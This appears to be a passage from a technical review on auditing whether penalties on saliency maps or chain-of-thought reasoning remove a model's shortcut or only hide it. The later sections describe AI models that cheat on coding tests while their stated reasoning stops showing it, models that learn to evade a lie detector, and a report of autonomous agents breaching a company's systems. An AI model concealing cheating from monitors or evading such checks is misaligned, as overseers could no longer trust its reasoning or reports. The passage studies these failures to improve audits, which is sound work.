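which is exactly the change from flipping the tag. This is true of any smooth model if everything else stays fixed, so a perfect integral contains the same information as the flip test.

Software approximates the integral using slopes at a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate for the cubic is 2.04, which is close enough. But a function such as $s - \sin(2\pi s)/2\pi$ has zero slope at every whole number, so adding up its slopes at the whole numbers from 0 to 255 gives 0, although its output changes by 255 over that range. The auditor can catch this error by comparing the estimate with the actual difference in outputs, but that requires running the flip test anyway.

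The usual integrated gradients map is a different measurement, because it moves every input value from the baseline at once. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give its exact form for a model with a single neuron, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. With a baseline $u$, the score for input value $i$ is

$$\left[f(x) - f(u)\right]\frac{w_i(x_i - u_i)}{w\cdot(x - u)}$$

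so the method divides the total change in output among the inputs according to how much each contributes to the weighted sum.

Suppose a model reports disease if either the tag or the lungs indicate it, $f = \min(1,\; s + c + 1)$. On an X-ray with $s = c = 1$, flipping the tag alone doesn't change the output, because the lungs keep it at 1. With a baseline of $s = c = -1$, however, integrated gradients gives the tag a score of 1, half of the total change. The score correctly shows that the tag would have been enough by itself, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the tag for this X-ray. To estimate reliance, the auditor should vary only the suspected features.

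Unlike flipping, the steepest slope gives a guarantee for values that nobody tried. As in R4, the output can change by at most the steepest slope times the distance moved, and interval bounds can certify this limit for small networks. A low limit rules out strong reliance on the feature, but a high one doesn't prove reliance. For $0.01\sin(1000x)$, the limit over a distance of 2 is 20, even though the output never varies by more than 0.02.

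### Removing regions in the order of each map

Heo and colleagues anticipated the objection that their retraining might have changed the network's reasoning as well as its saliency map. To check, they removed parts of each image in the order in which a map ranked them, from most to least important, and recorded how the network's prediction degraded. They summarized the result as the area over the prediction curve (AOPC). If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $f$ is the score of the class in question, then

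$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

averaged over the images. A high value means that the score fell quickly, so the map ranked the parts that mattered near the top.

The test is most informative when the auditor runs both networks with both maps. If the retraining moved the network from one region to another, each network should degrade fastest under its own map. If the retraining changed only the map, the pattern is different:

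| | Old map's order | New map's order |
|---|---|---|
| **Old network, after a correction** | fast | slow |
| **New network, after a correction** | slow | fast |
| **Old network, after concealment** | fast | slow |
| **New network, after concealment** | fast | slow |

Heo and colleagues ran this cross-check with 10,000 ImageNet validation images on a DenseNet121 that they had retrained to lower the Grad-CAM scores of the originally highest-ranked pixels. The original and retrained networks degraded almost identically when pixels were removed in the order given by the original map. Both networks degraded more slowly when pixels were removed in the retrained network's map order than when they were removed at random.

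The new network's own map was a worse guide to that network than a random ordering of pixels, while the old network's map still described the new network well. This is strong evidence of concealment, because a map that was merely noisy would do about as well as a random ordering. To do worse, a map has to rank important pixels systematically low, which is what the penalty trained the new network's map to do.

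However, the paper reports the check for only one of its 24 manipulated networks, and the curves are averages. As an elephant disappears from a picture, two networks could lose confidence at the same rate even if one uses the trunk and the other uses the skin. The check is therefore better evidence that a network still uses the same region than that it still uses the same feature.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examined retraining without any concealment. The older model's explanation remained partly valid for the newer model, but the newer model's own explanation was better. Altering the features that the newer explanation ranked highest moved the newer model's score about 25% to 30% more than altering those the older explanation ranked highest. In the manipulated DenseNet121, by contrast, the old map was better than the new one.

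The two networks' starting confidence can also affect the result, since a score that starts at 0.95 can fall further than one that starts at 0.60. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore groups detections by initial confidence and compares only within each group. An auditor can do the same with the old and new networks.

### Are the answers on damaged images meaningful?

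An image with half its pixels missing is unlike anything a network saw in training, and this unfamiliarity can itself lower the network's accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant colour, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The images still contained most of the information, so most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar look.

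"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" recommends removing the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest, retraining on the altered images, and then measuring accuracy. The method is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The paper acknowledges that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the map, which is a serious limitation for an audit. If we removed the grey patch from every Decoy MNIST image and retrained, the new network would learn to read the digits, and its accuracy would be high. We would learn that the patch isn't necessary for the task, but not whether the audited network relied on it.

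In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that for one particular trained network, replacing the features is clearly what changed the output. Their concern is instead that the network has learned nothing from data about how to treat such inputs, so its answers depend partly on its random initial weights. For example, if a network has learned the sentiment of individual words but has never seen a blank, its answer to a blank is largely accidental.

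One proposed solution is to add damaged copies of the inputs to the training data. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six text data sets. A developer can train this way before an audit, but an auditor can't retrain a finished network without changing it.

The objection is weaker when comparing two networks, because both receive the same damaged images and the new network started from the old one's weights. Retraining could still have made the new network more or less sensitive to damage in general, so the auditor should also remove pixels from both networks' inputs in random order, as Heo and colleagues did.

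The choice of filling also affects the result. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a blank area on the left reveals the answer, and a retrained network can learn to use it. They fill the gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus noise, so that its outline is hard to detect. With this filling, retraining made little difference to how saliency methods ranked, and skipping it saved up to 99% of the computation. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both evaluation methods have a persistent bias related to a map's blurriness, so the auditor should be careful when comparing a coarse Grad-CAM map with a sharp gradient map.

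Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several fillings on breast MRI scans. They measured the area under the confidence curve, which is lower when confidence falls faster. With black filling, the area was nearly the same for Grad-CAM's order (0.347) and a random order (0.355). Their classifier was a transformer, which divides each slice of the scan into patches, so they could also make it skip the removed patches. The area was then 0.336 for Grad-CAM's order and 0.512 for a random order. An auditor who used black filling might have concluded that the map was no better than chance. The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans, so the exact numbers may not carry over to more accurate classifiers.

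Another option is to regenerate the input instead of filling in the removed part, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) does for video. The paper uses random deletions of the same number of elements as a control.

None of these remedies guarantees that a removal test will detect a misleading explanation. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), two common scores detected manipulated explanations only 50% of the time. A model might also answer differently when its inputs look altered. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) detects this by comparing the model's behaviour on natural and altered inputs.

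### Comparing with other saliency methods

A quicker check, which needs no edited images, is to compute maps with methods that the developer did not penalize. If the tag disappears from the Grad-CAM map after retraining but not from the LRP map, the auditor has a reason to investigate further. This check would have exposed the VGG19 that Heo and colleagues trained to make Grad-CAM highlight the edge of the picture, because that manipulation rarely carried over to LRP.

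If the other maps also look clean, the auditor has learned less, because a penalty on one method can change the maps from several, as it did in the experiments by Dimanov and colleagues. For the model $f = s'$, every method that measures the tag's own contribution should correctly give it a score of zero.

Disagreement between saliency maps from different methods doesn't prove concealment. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of users had encountered conflicting explanations for the same prediction. The auditor should therefore compare the methods on the old network first, because the retraining only needs to account for disagreements that weren't already there.

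SmoothGrad is harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues had to accept a loss of about 10 points of top-5 accuracy to manipulate it on VGG19, and an auditor with both the original and manipulated networks would notice that loss.

They also tested whether random noise in the network's weights would expose the manipulation. It seemed plausible that it might, because small amounts of noise can expose some adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. They added increasing amounts of noise to a ResNet50 and to a version retrained so that its saliency maps highlighted the edge of the picture. The two networks lost accuracy at very similar rates, and the false maps didn't change much, so the false maps did not depend on precise weight values.

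Training a network to resist adversarial inputs didn't prevent the manipulation either. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 this way, then manipulated its Grad-CAM maps while continuing the same training. The maps moved to the edge of the picture, and the network kept its accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images.

### Intervening inside the network

An auditor can't change some shortcuts in the input, such as the view of a chest X-ray, but may be able to find where the network represents that information and change it there.

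One way is to look, as Fel and colleagues did, for a direction $v$ in the network's internal activations, of length 1, along which images with and without the feature differ. If $h$ is the activation for one image and $\bar h$ is the average activation for the other group, the auditor replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \left(v\cdot \bar h - v\cdot h\right)v$$

This changes the activation only along $v$. The auditor then runs the remaining layers and measures how much the output changes. Repeating the test with random directions shows how much a disturbance of that size would change the output anyway.

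Finding the direction shows only that the information is present. Suppose a layer contains both $c$ and $s$, and the output is $c$. A probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) could read the tag from this layer with perfect accuracy, but replacing the tag's value there would not change the output, because the later layers don't use it.

*Spuriosity Rankings* gives a practical example of this difference. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their networks, using images with weak misleading cues. This closed the accuracy gap between images with strong and weak cues, with little loss of overall accuracy. The earlier layers did not change, so a probe on the last layer's input would find as much information about the cues as before. An auditor who relied on the probe would wrongly conclude that the retraining had no effect.

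An internal intervention can also help interpret a removal test. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, studied the reverse test, which restores the most important pixels to an empty image first. They searched for the pixel order that restored a network's prediction fastest. For each original image, they also identified the internal channels that supported the prediction by repeatedly switching off the most influential remaining channel until the predicted probability fell below half its original value. When they repeated the pixel test with those channels switched off, the order they had found kept about 79% to 82% of its score. The restored pixels were producing the right answer mostly through channels that the original prediction had not depended on.

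A map can therefore score very well on a pixel test without showing how the network reached its original answer. Zhang and McMillan got this result by optimizing the pixel order directly for the test, so ordinary saliency maps may be affected less.

Intervening inside the model requires more assumptions than changing the input. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* notes that conclusions from these interventions depend on the examples used to find the concept. If the images with the tag also show older patients, the concept direction will mix the tag with age. The choice of replacement values also matters. Zhang and McMillan switched channels off completely because replacing them with average values can introduce signals that resemble real features.

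The auditor also has to find the direction separately in each network. When Fel and colleagues kept the direction fixed during training, the information about the background moved to another direction. If changing the old direction doesn't affect the new network, the network may have stopped using the feature, or it may now store it elsewhere, so a positive result from an internal intervention is more convincing than a negative one.

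### When the map moves without any penalty

Saliency maps can change a lot during ordinary training, so a large $\Delta M_S$ isn't evidence of manipulation. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories, first training only the new layers at the end of each network and then adjusting earlier layers as well. They compared the maps from the two phases on 2,430 images that every network classified correctly after both phases.

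For each map, they marked the area with scores above a fifth of the maximum. The table gives the overlap (IoU) between the areas from the two phases, for two relatives of Grad-CAM:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Two areas of the same size with an overlap of 0.383 share only about 55% of their pixels. The most stable network was InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. An auditor using only one method could easily attribute a shift of this size to a penalty, or miss a real shift.

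Some of these shifts may reflect real changes in what the networks rely on. The networks predicted the same classes for the chosen images, but their overall AUC rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99, so they had learned something new. Elangovan and Ting attribute the shifts to reorganization inside the networks, but they didn't test this by changing features in the images.

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) gives an example in which changes in the map probably reflected a change in the model. Dhayalkar trained small language models for five epochs (passes through the data) and tracked how each word's importance changed between epochs. In one experiment, 80% of the training examples began with a planted word that predicted the label. The share of importance on this word rose during training, while accuracy on normal text remained fairly high. For one model, accuracy peaked at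 84.6%, compared with 88.9% when no examples had the planted word. A drop of this size suggests that the model had come to rely on the planted word.

A model can also change while its saliency maps stay almost the same. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) studied methods that adjust a network to new hospitals while it is in use. Some methods changed the saliency map for the same tissue image. Others left the maps almost unchanged but made the network's confidence estimates less accurate.

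Small differences between inputs can also produce a false alarm. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial inputs. They changed each image slightly, without changing the prediction, and measured how much the map changed relative to the output. On small pictures of clothing, this measure of instability was 11.0 for the ordinary network and 13.1 for the resistant one. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 2.74 and 2.88. The auditor should therefore give both networks exactly the same files, since resizing or compressing an image again could be enough to change the map. Each measurement compared maps within one network, so the result doesn't show how maps change with retraining.

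Some explanation methods also involve random sampling. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), explanations from versions of SHAP can vary from one training checkpoint to the next even when predictions are stable. Running the method several times on the old network shows how much of the variation comes from sampling.

If the training data are available, the auditor can continue training a copy of the old network for the same number of steps without the penalty, to see how much the map and the network's reliance on the tag normally change. Suppose the tag's share of the map falls by 0.02 in this copy and by 0.29 in the penalized network, while reliance on the tag and its known proxies falls by 0.01 in both. The extra 0.27 drop in the tag's share then came with no extra drop in reliance.

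## What can an auditor conclude without knowing the shortcut or seeing the original model?

To compare a network before and after retraining, an auditor needs both versions and a feature to test. Outside auditors often have only the retrained version and don't know which feature to test. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier may receive only the finished network, with no hint that some of the training images carried tags. Not knowing about the tags is the bigger problem, because an auditor who thought to test them could do so without the original network, by adding or removing a tag and checking whether the output changes.

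### When nobody has named the feature

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't suspect. They planted one of three signals in real images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blur over the background. During training, the signal appeared only in images of one class. The tasks were to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and tell ten dog breeds apart.

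To check that a network used the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to another class and measured how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. A network counted as relying on the signal if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. They used no explanation penalty, so nothing in training pushed the explanations away from the signal.

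They then tried three kinds of explanation. The first was saliency maps, made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The second was TCAV, a concept method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. The third was influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each affects the loss on a given test image.

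For the maps, they measured the structural similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. All the images in this comparison contained the tag:

| Saliency method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
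| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether the network used it or ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was closer to the ideal map for networks that ignored the tag than for those that used it. The blur was much harder to see. For networks that relied on it, the similarity on the hand X-rays was only 0.13 to 0.21.

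A user who doesn't suspect a tag will probably look at images without one. On hand X-rays without a tag, the similarity between the maps of a tag-reliant network and a normal one was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. Even where the similarity was low, a user would need a normal network for comparison to notice the difference, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag.

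TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between normal and reliant networks. Influence functions did better on the blur. For a test image with a planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained that signal if the network relied on it. The user still has to pick such an image and notice what the training images have in common. When the researchers tried to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, they isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

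The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With no explanation, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted signal was 4. With any of the explanations, it was 3 among people who had not been warned about such signals. People who had been warned and used TCAV gave it a median rating of 2, the only median below the middle of the scale. Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, although those who saw influence functions also gave the normal classifier a median rating of 3.

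These methods had full access to the networks' weights, and influence functions also used the training data, so access alone doesn't make up for not knowing what to look for. Data from another source can help more. If a classifier's accuracy drops at a new hospital, it may have relied on something misleading in its training data, even if nobody can yet identify what.

### When only the retrained model is available

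Suppose the auditor suspects the tag but has only the retrained network, whose saliency map gives the tag 1% of the total score. The penalty may have removed the model's reliance on the tag, or it may have lowered only the tag's score on the map. The model may also never have used the tag, or the saliency method may miss the model's use of it, as gradient maps did for a DenseNet-121 that used the tags on chest X-rays.

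An auditor can still measure a model's reliance on the tag by flipping it, because reliance is defined without reference to any earlier model. If the flip changes the probability by 0.10 on average, the model relies on the tag and the map is misleading. The auditor can't tell whether the penalty reduced reliance from 0.15 to 0.10 or left it at 0.10. A regulator deciding whether a hospital may use the model needs only the current figure. The history matters for deciding whether the developer concealed something, but a misleading map doesn't prove concealment, because penalties applied in good faith have also produced misleading maps.

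With only the submitted network, an auditor can also measure accuracy on images where the tag misleads and compute limits on the network's steepest slope. The auditor can also check whether the network's own map ranks pixels worse than a random order does, as it did in Heo and colleagues' manipulated DenseNet121. But a penalty that hides one small tag might leave the rest of the ranking informative, so the map could still beat a random order.

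Comparing saliency methods becomes less useful because the auditor can't check how much the methods disagreed before retraining. The auditor could train new networks on the developer's data as stand-ins for the original. But networks with similar accuracy can rely on different features, so the stand-ins show what ordinary training tends to produce but can't establish which features the original relied on.

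### The same score for different models

Using a saliency method with better theoretical properties than the plain gradient may not let an auditor avoid interventions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of the most popular properties don't provide the guarantee an auditor would want.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

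$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

The baseline $\mu$ can be a single input, such as a black image, or a whole data set. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear.

The auditor wants to know how the model behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value, for instance whether the output changes or stays constant. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a change when there is one, and specificity is the probability of reporting no change when there is none, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method,

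$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline outside the range in question. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

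The idea of the proof is clearest for a model that depends on one feature. Completeness and linearity then force the score to be

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j)$$

which involves the model's output at the input and over the baseline, but not its behaviour around the input. Take an input of 1, a baseline of 0, and a range from 0.8 to 1.2. A model that always outputs 0 gets a score of 0. So does a model that climbs from $-1$ to 1 across the range, passes through 0 at the input, and bends back to 0 at the baseline. If we lower this second model's output at the baseline to $-1$, its score becomes 1, although nothing has changed near the input. Any local behaviour can be paired with any score in this way.

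The theorem doesn't cover a tag with only two values if the baseline is the other value. In that case, integrated gradients gives exactly the effect of flipping the tag for a model that depends on the tag alone. If the model uses several features, the attribution can differ from that effect, as it did for the model that reported disease if either the tag or the lungs indicated it.

The theorem is also about the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight data sets with ten networks each. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted an unusually large change in the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, but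 each feature was a single pixel, so the result may not apply to a whole tag.

The plain gradient escapes the theorem for small enough changes, but the appearance of a tag is a large change.

What remains possible is to define the task and query the model directly. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, an auditor who tries $n$ random values of one feature within a distance $\delta$ can detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with

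$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and no false alarms. With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten pixels that vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. If the auditor knows that the ten pixels form a watermark that is either present or absent, one pair of queries per image is enough. But this approach requires some limit on $L$, and developers rarely know one for a large network.

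### Claims about what audits can never detect

Researchers often use "fairwashing" for explanations that make an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, studied a version in which a company explains an unfair model with a simpler, fairer one that gives nearly the same answers. They expect detection to be difficult in practice because such an explanation could also justify later decisions it was not built for and could transfer to other models.

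In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that explanation methods that only query a model can never certify that it is fair. Their proof uses a hypothetical model that behaves like a fair one on the auditor's queries and unfairly on all other inputs.

The claim relies on a definition under which a model is fair if its explanations don't depend on a person's group once the relevant features are the same. Two models with identical explanations for every person are therefore either both fair or both unfair. The proof works only because the explanations match at the auditor's queries and can differ elsewhere, so it applies when the developer can tell those queries from real use. It doesn't show that someone who tests real records on a fixed network will be fooled.

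Popoola and Sheppard's review also wrongly credits *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023) with attacks that shift explanations away from protected attributes and a proof that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm is likely to exist for all cases. The cited work is a short position paper on monitoring models that might hide their goals. It contains no such attacks or proof and doesn't discuss fairwashing.

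*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows that it can be computationally hard for an auditor to find a group, among all combinations of protected attributes, that a model treats differently. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, such groups. The data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but the search is as hard as a learning problem that is believed to be intractable in the worst case. The result concerns a model's outputs, not its explanations, and heuristics worked well on a crime data set with 18 protected attributes. It is most relevant to an auditor searching for an unknown shortcut, because someone who has already named the feature doesn't have to search.

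Other recent work tries to make false answers harder to give. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the provider can't tailor its changes to the audit set, so it has to falsify more answers. The auditor also includes some queries whose answers it already knows from another source. If there are $k$ of these, each present with probability $q$, and the provider falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers, the chance of catching it is

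$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

If all 50 known answers are present, an auditor detects falsification 64% of the time when 2% of the answers are falsified and more than 99% of the time when 10% are.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) compares two imperfect sources of a model's answers. On the Adult data, this comparison caught 80% of manipulations that flipped answers at random, but only 57% of those that shifted the scores. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), a score called AXE always ranked the correct explanations above the manipulated ones in a reproduction of a known attack. These results show that particular manipulations can be detected, but *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) states that fairwashing can't be eliminated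 completely in general.

### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map only | What one method highlights | Reliance |
| Queries with chosen inputs | Reliance on a named feature, at the values tried | Unnamed features and untested values |
| Weights | Maps from other methods, effects of internal changes, and limits over a whole range for small networks | Unnamed features |
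| Training data | Which features predict the label, and which could act as proxies | Whether this model uses them |
| Training code and saved checkpoints | The original model, the penalty and its target | Training runs that the developer discarded |
| A plan registered before training | Whether the model came from the planned search | Shortcuts that nobody anticipated |

More access helps with some questions more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see. When the auditors estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs contain the information needed to estimate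 this gap. They also contain the information needed to measure how much a classifier relies on a given feature, so an auditor who has named a feature would probably gain more from extra queries than from the weights.

The result was different when a developer answered a query with the model's response to another input. Auditors that saw only the prediction did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50. Seeing the raw score and all the hidden layers raised this to about 0.69 on average, which is still modest, although better auditing methods might do more with the same access. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

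Training records are the most direct evidence of what a penalty did. If they include the checkpoint from before the penalty, the auditor has the original model and can measure the change in reliance. The training code shows which scores the penalty lowered but not whether reliance fell, so the auditor still has to run the intervention tests.

Records can also leave out the runs that the developer rejected. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) distinguish editing a model's parameters by hand from training many reasonable models and picking the most convenient one. By editing parameters, they could reverse the decision for every person but one in the validation sets of four data sets, while keeping a standard measure of prediction error within 1% of the original model's. They expect an auditor with the training data and code to catch such edits, assuming that developers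 don't lie outright. A model picked from many would pass, because the code and data reproduce it exactly.

A developer could do the same with saliency maps by training 50 networks with different random seeds and submitting the one with the cleanest map. Chou and colleagues recommend that developers register their search plan in advance. Cryptographic proof of training helps less, because it shows only that a training run could have produced the model. The developer also supplies the data and the run records.

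Auditors may get far less access than this. According to Goyal and colleagues, after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't run even the equivalent of flipping a tag.

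## Does the same problem arise when the penalty falls on a language model's stated reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. Developers check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble such as a plan to cheat on a task, often using a second language model as a monitor. Like a saliency map, the chain of thought is an explanation that accompanies a decision, and developers can train against it.

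They do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With a penalty on the reasoning, the score is

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda\cdot\text{penalty on the stated reasoning}$$

which has the same two parts as the general loss for explanation penalties, with the signs reversed because training maximizes a score.

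Suppose a model writes code, gets 1 point if the code passes some tests, and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions cheating on them. It makes four attempts at a problem:

| Attempt | Score | Score minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest code that passes | 1 | +0.5 |
| Honest code that fails | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cheating, mentioned in the reasoning | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cheating, not mentioned | 1 | +0.5 |

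Training reinforces attempts that score above average, so it favours honest success and unmentioned cheating equally, much as the Decoy MNIST labels favour the digit and the grey patch equally. If the model can't solve the problem honestly, only unmentioned cheating scores above average.

### Penalizing talk of cheating

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained coding agents with such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A monitor read the agents' reasoning and lowered the reward when it found a plan to cheat. The researchers measured the cheating using information that played no part in the training. A limited amount of this training improved the agents' behaviour. With more of it, the agents still cheated at a significant rate, but their reasoning stopped revealing it.

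The two effects can also occur together. Suppose a model cheats on 1,000 tasks before the penalty, mentioning it in 900 cases and leaving it out in 100. After the penalty, it cheats on 560 of the same tasks, mentioning it in 360 and leaving it out in 200.

Someone who only read the reasoning would see cheating fall by 60%, when it had actually fallen by 44% and the number of hidden cases had doubled. The penalty would have partly corrected the cheating and partly concealed it, and only a count of the cheating that didn't rely on the reasoning could show this.

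### When does a penalty on the text hide the behaviour?

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether training against the chain of thought makes it less informative. To explain this, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) propose in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* that a reward for the final output affects the computation that produces it, while a reward for the reasoning affects only the text. They sort pairs of rewards into three kinds.

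A reward on a model's stated reasoning conflicts with a reward on its task performance if reasoning text that scores well can't accurately describe the computation that does well on the task. The standard example is a model that can pass tests by cheating but is penalized when a monitor finds cheating in its stated reasoning. The two rewards are orthogonal if some high-scoring text is also accurate. For example, a model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can still state that it plans to cheat. The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text forces the model to do better work, as when a penalty falls on faulty steps in a derivation.

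Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks: inserting a backdoor into code and keeping track of a series of coin flips. Monitors became much less able to follow the reasoning when the rewards conflicted, but not when they were orthogonal or aligned. A penalty can cause a conflict without targeting a particular topic. In the coin task, a penalty on length made the reasoning ambiguous.

The conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, because the models strongly tended to reason openly. Some earlier experiments may therefore have found no hidden behaviour because they stopped too soon. The difficulty also fits Baker and colleagues' finding that the amount of training mattered.

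The same distinction helps with input gradients. On Decoy MNIST, a network can satisfy both parts of the loss by reading the digit, so the penalty doesn't conflict with the task. If the core feature is too hard to learn, as it may have been for the knee X-rays, the task loss rewards using the tag while the penalty discourages visible gradients on it.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when a penalty on a model's answers, rather than on its reasoning, makes the model honest and when it only teaches the model to pass the lie detector.

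The data set contains about 65,000 examples. Each gives the model background facts and a question, with one truthful answer and one deceptive answer, meaning one the background directly contradicts. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector was a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, and they used it only to label the training data. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. The score of 2 represents human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't notice that it is false. A separate judge, GPT-4o, then checked whether the trained model's answers were deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so small differences between low deception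 rates don't mean much.

Three of the trained models show how much the results varied:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model tries out its own answers. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers written in advance, so the model explores much less.

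**Detector accuracy** mattered most for GRPO. When the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, the deception rate jumped to over 85%. This is a surprisingly high threshold. If the detector catches a fraction $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1 - t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

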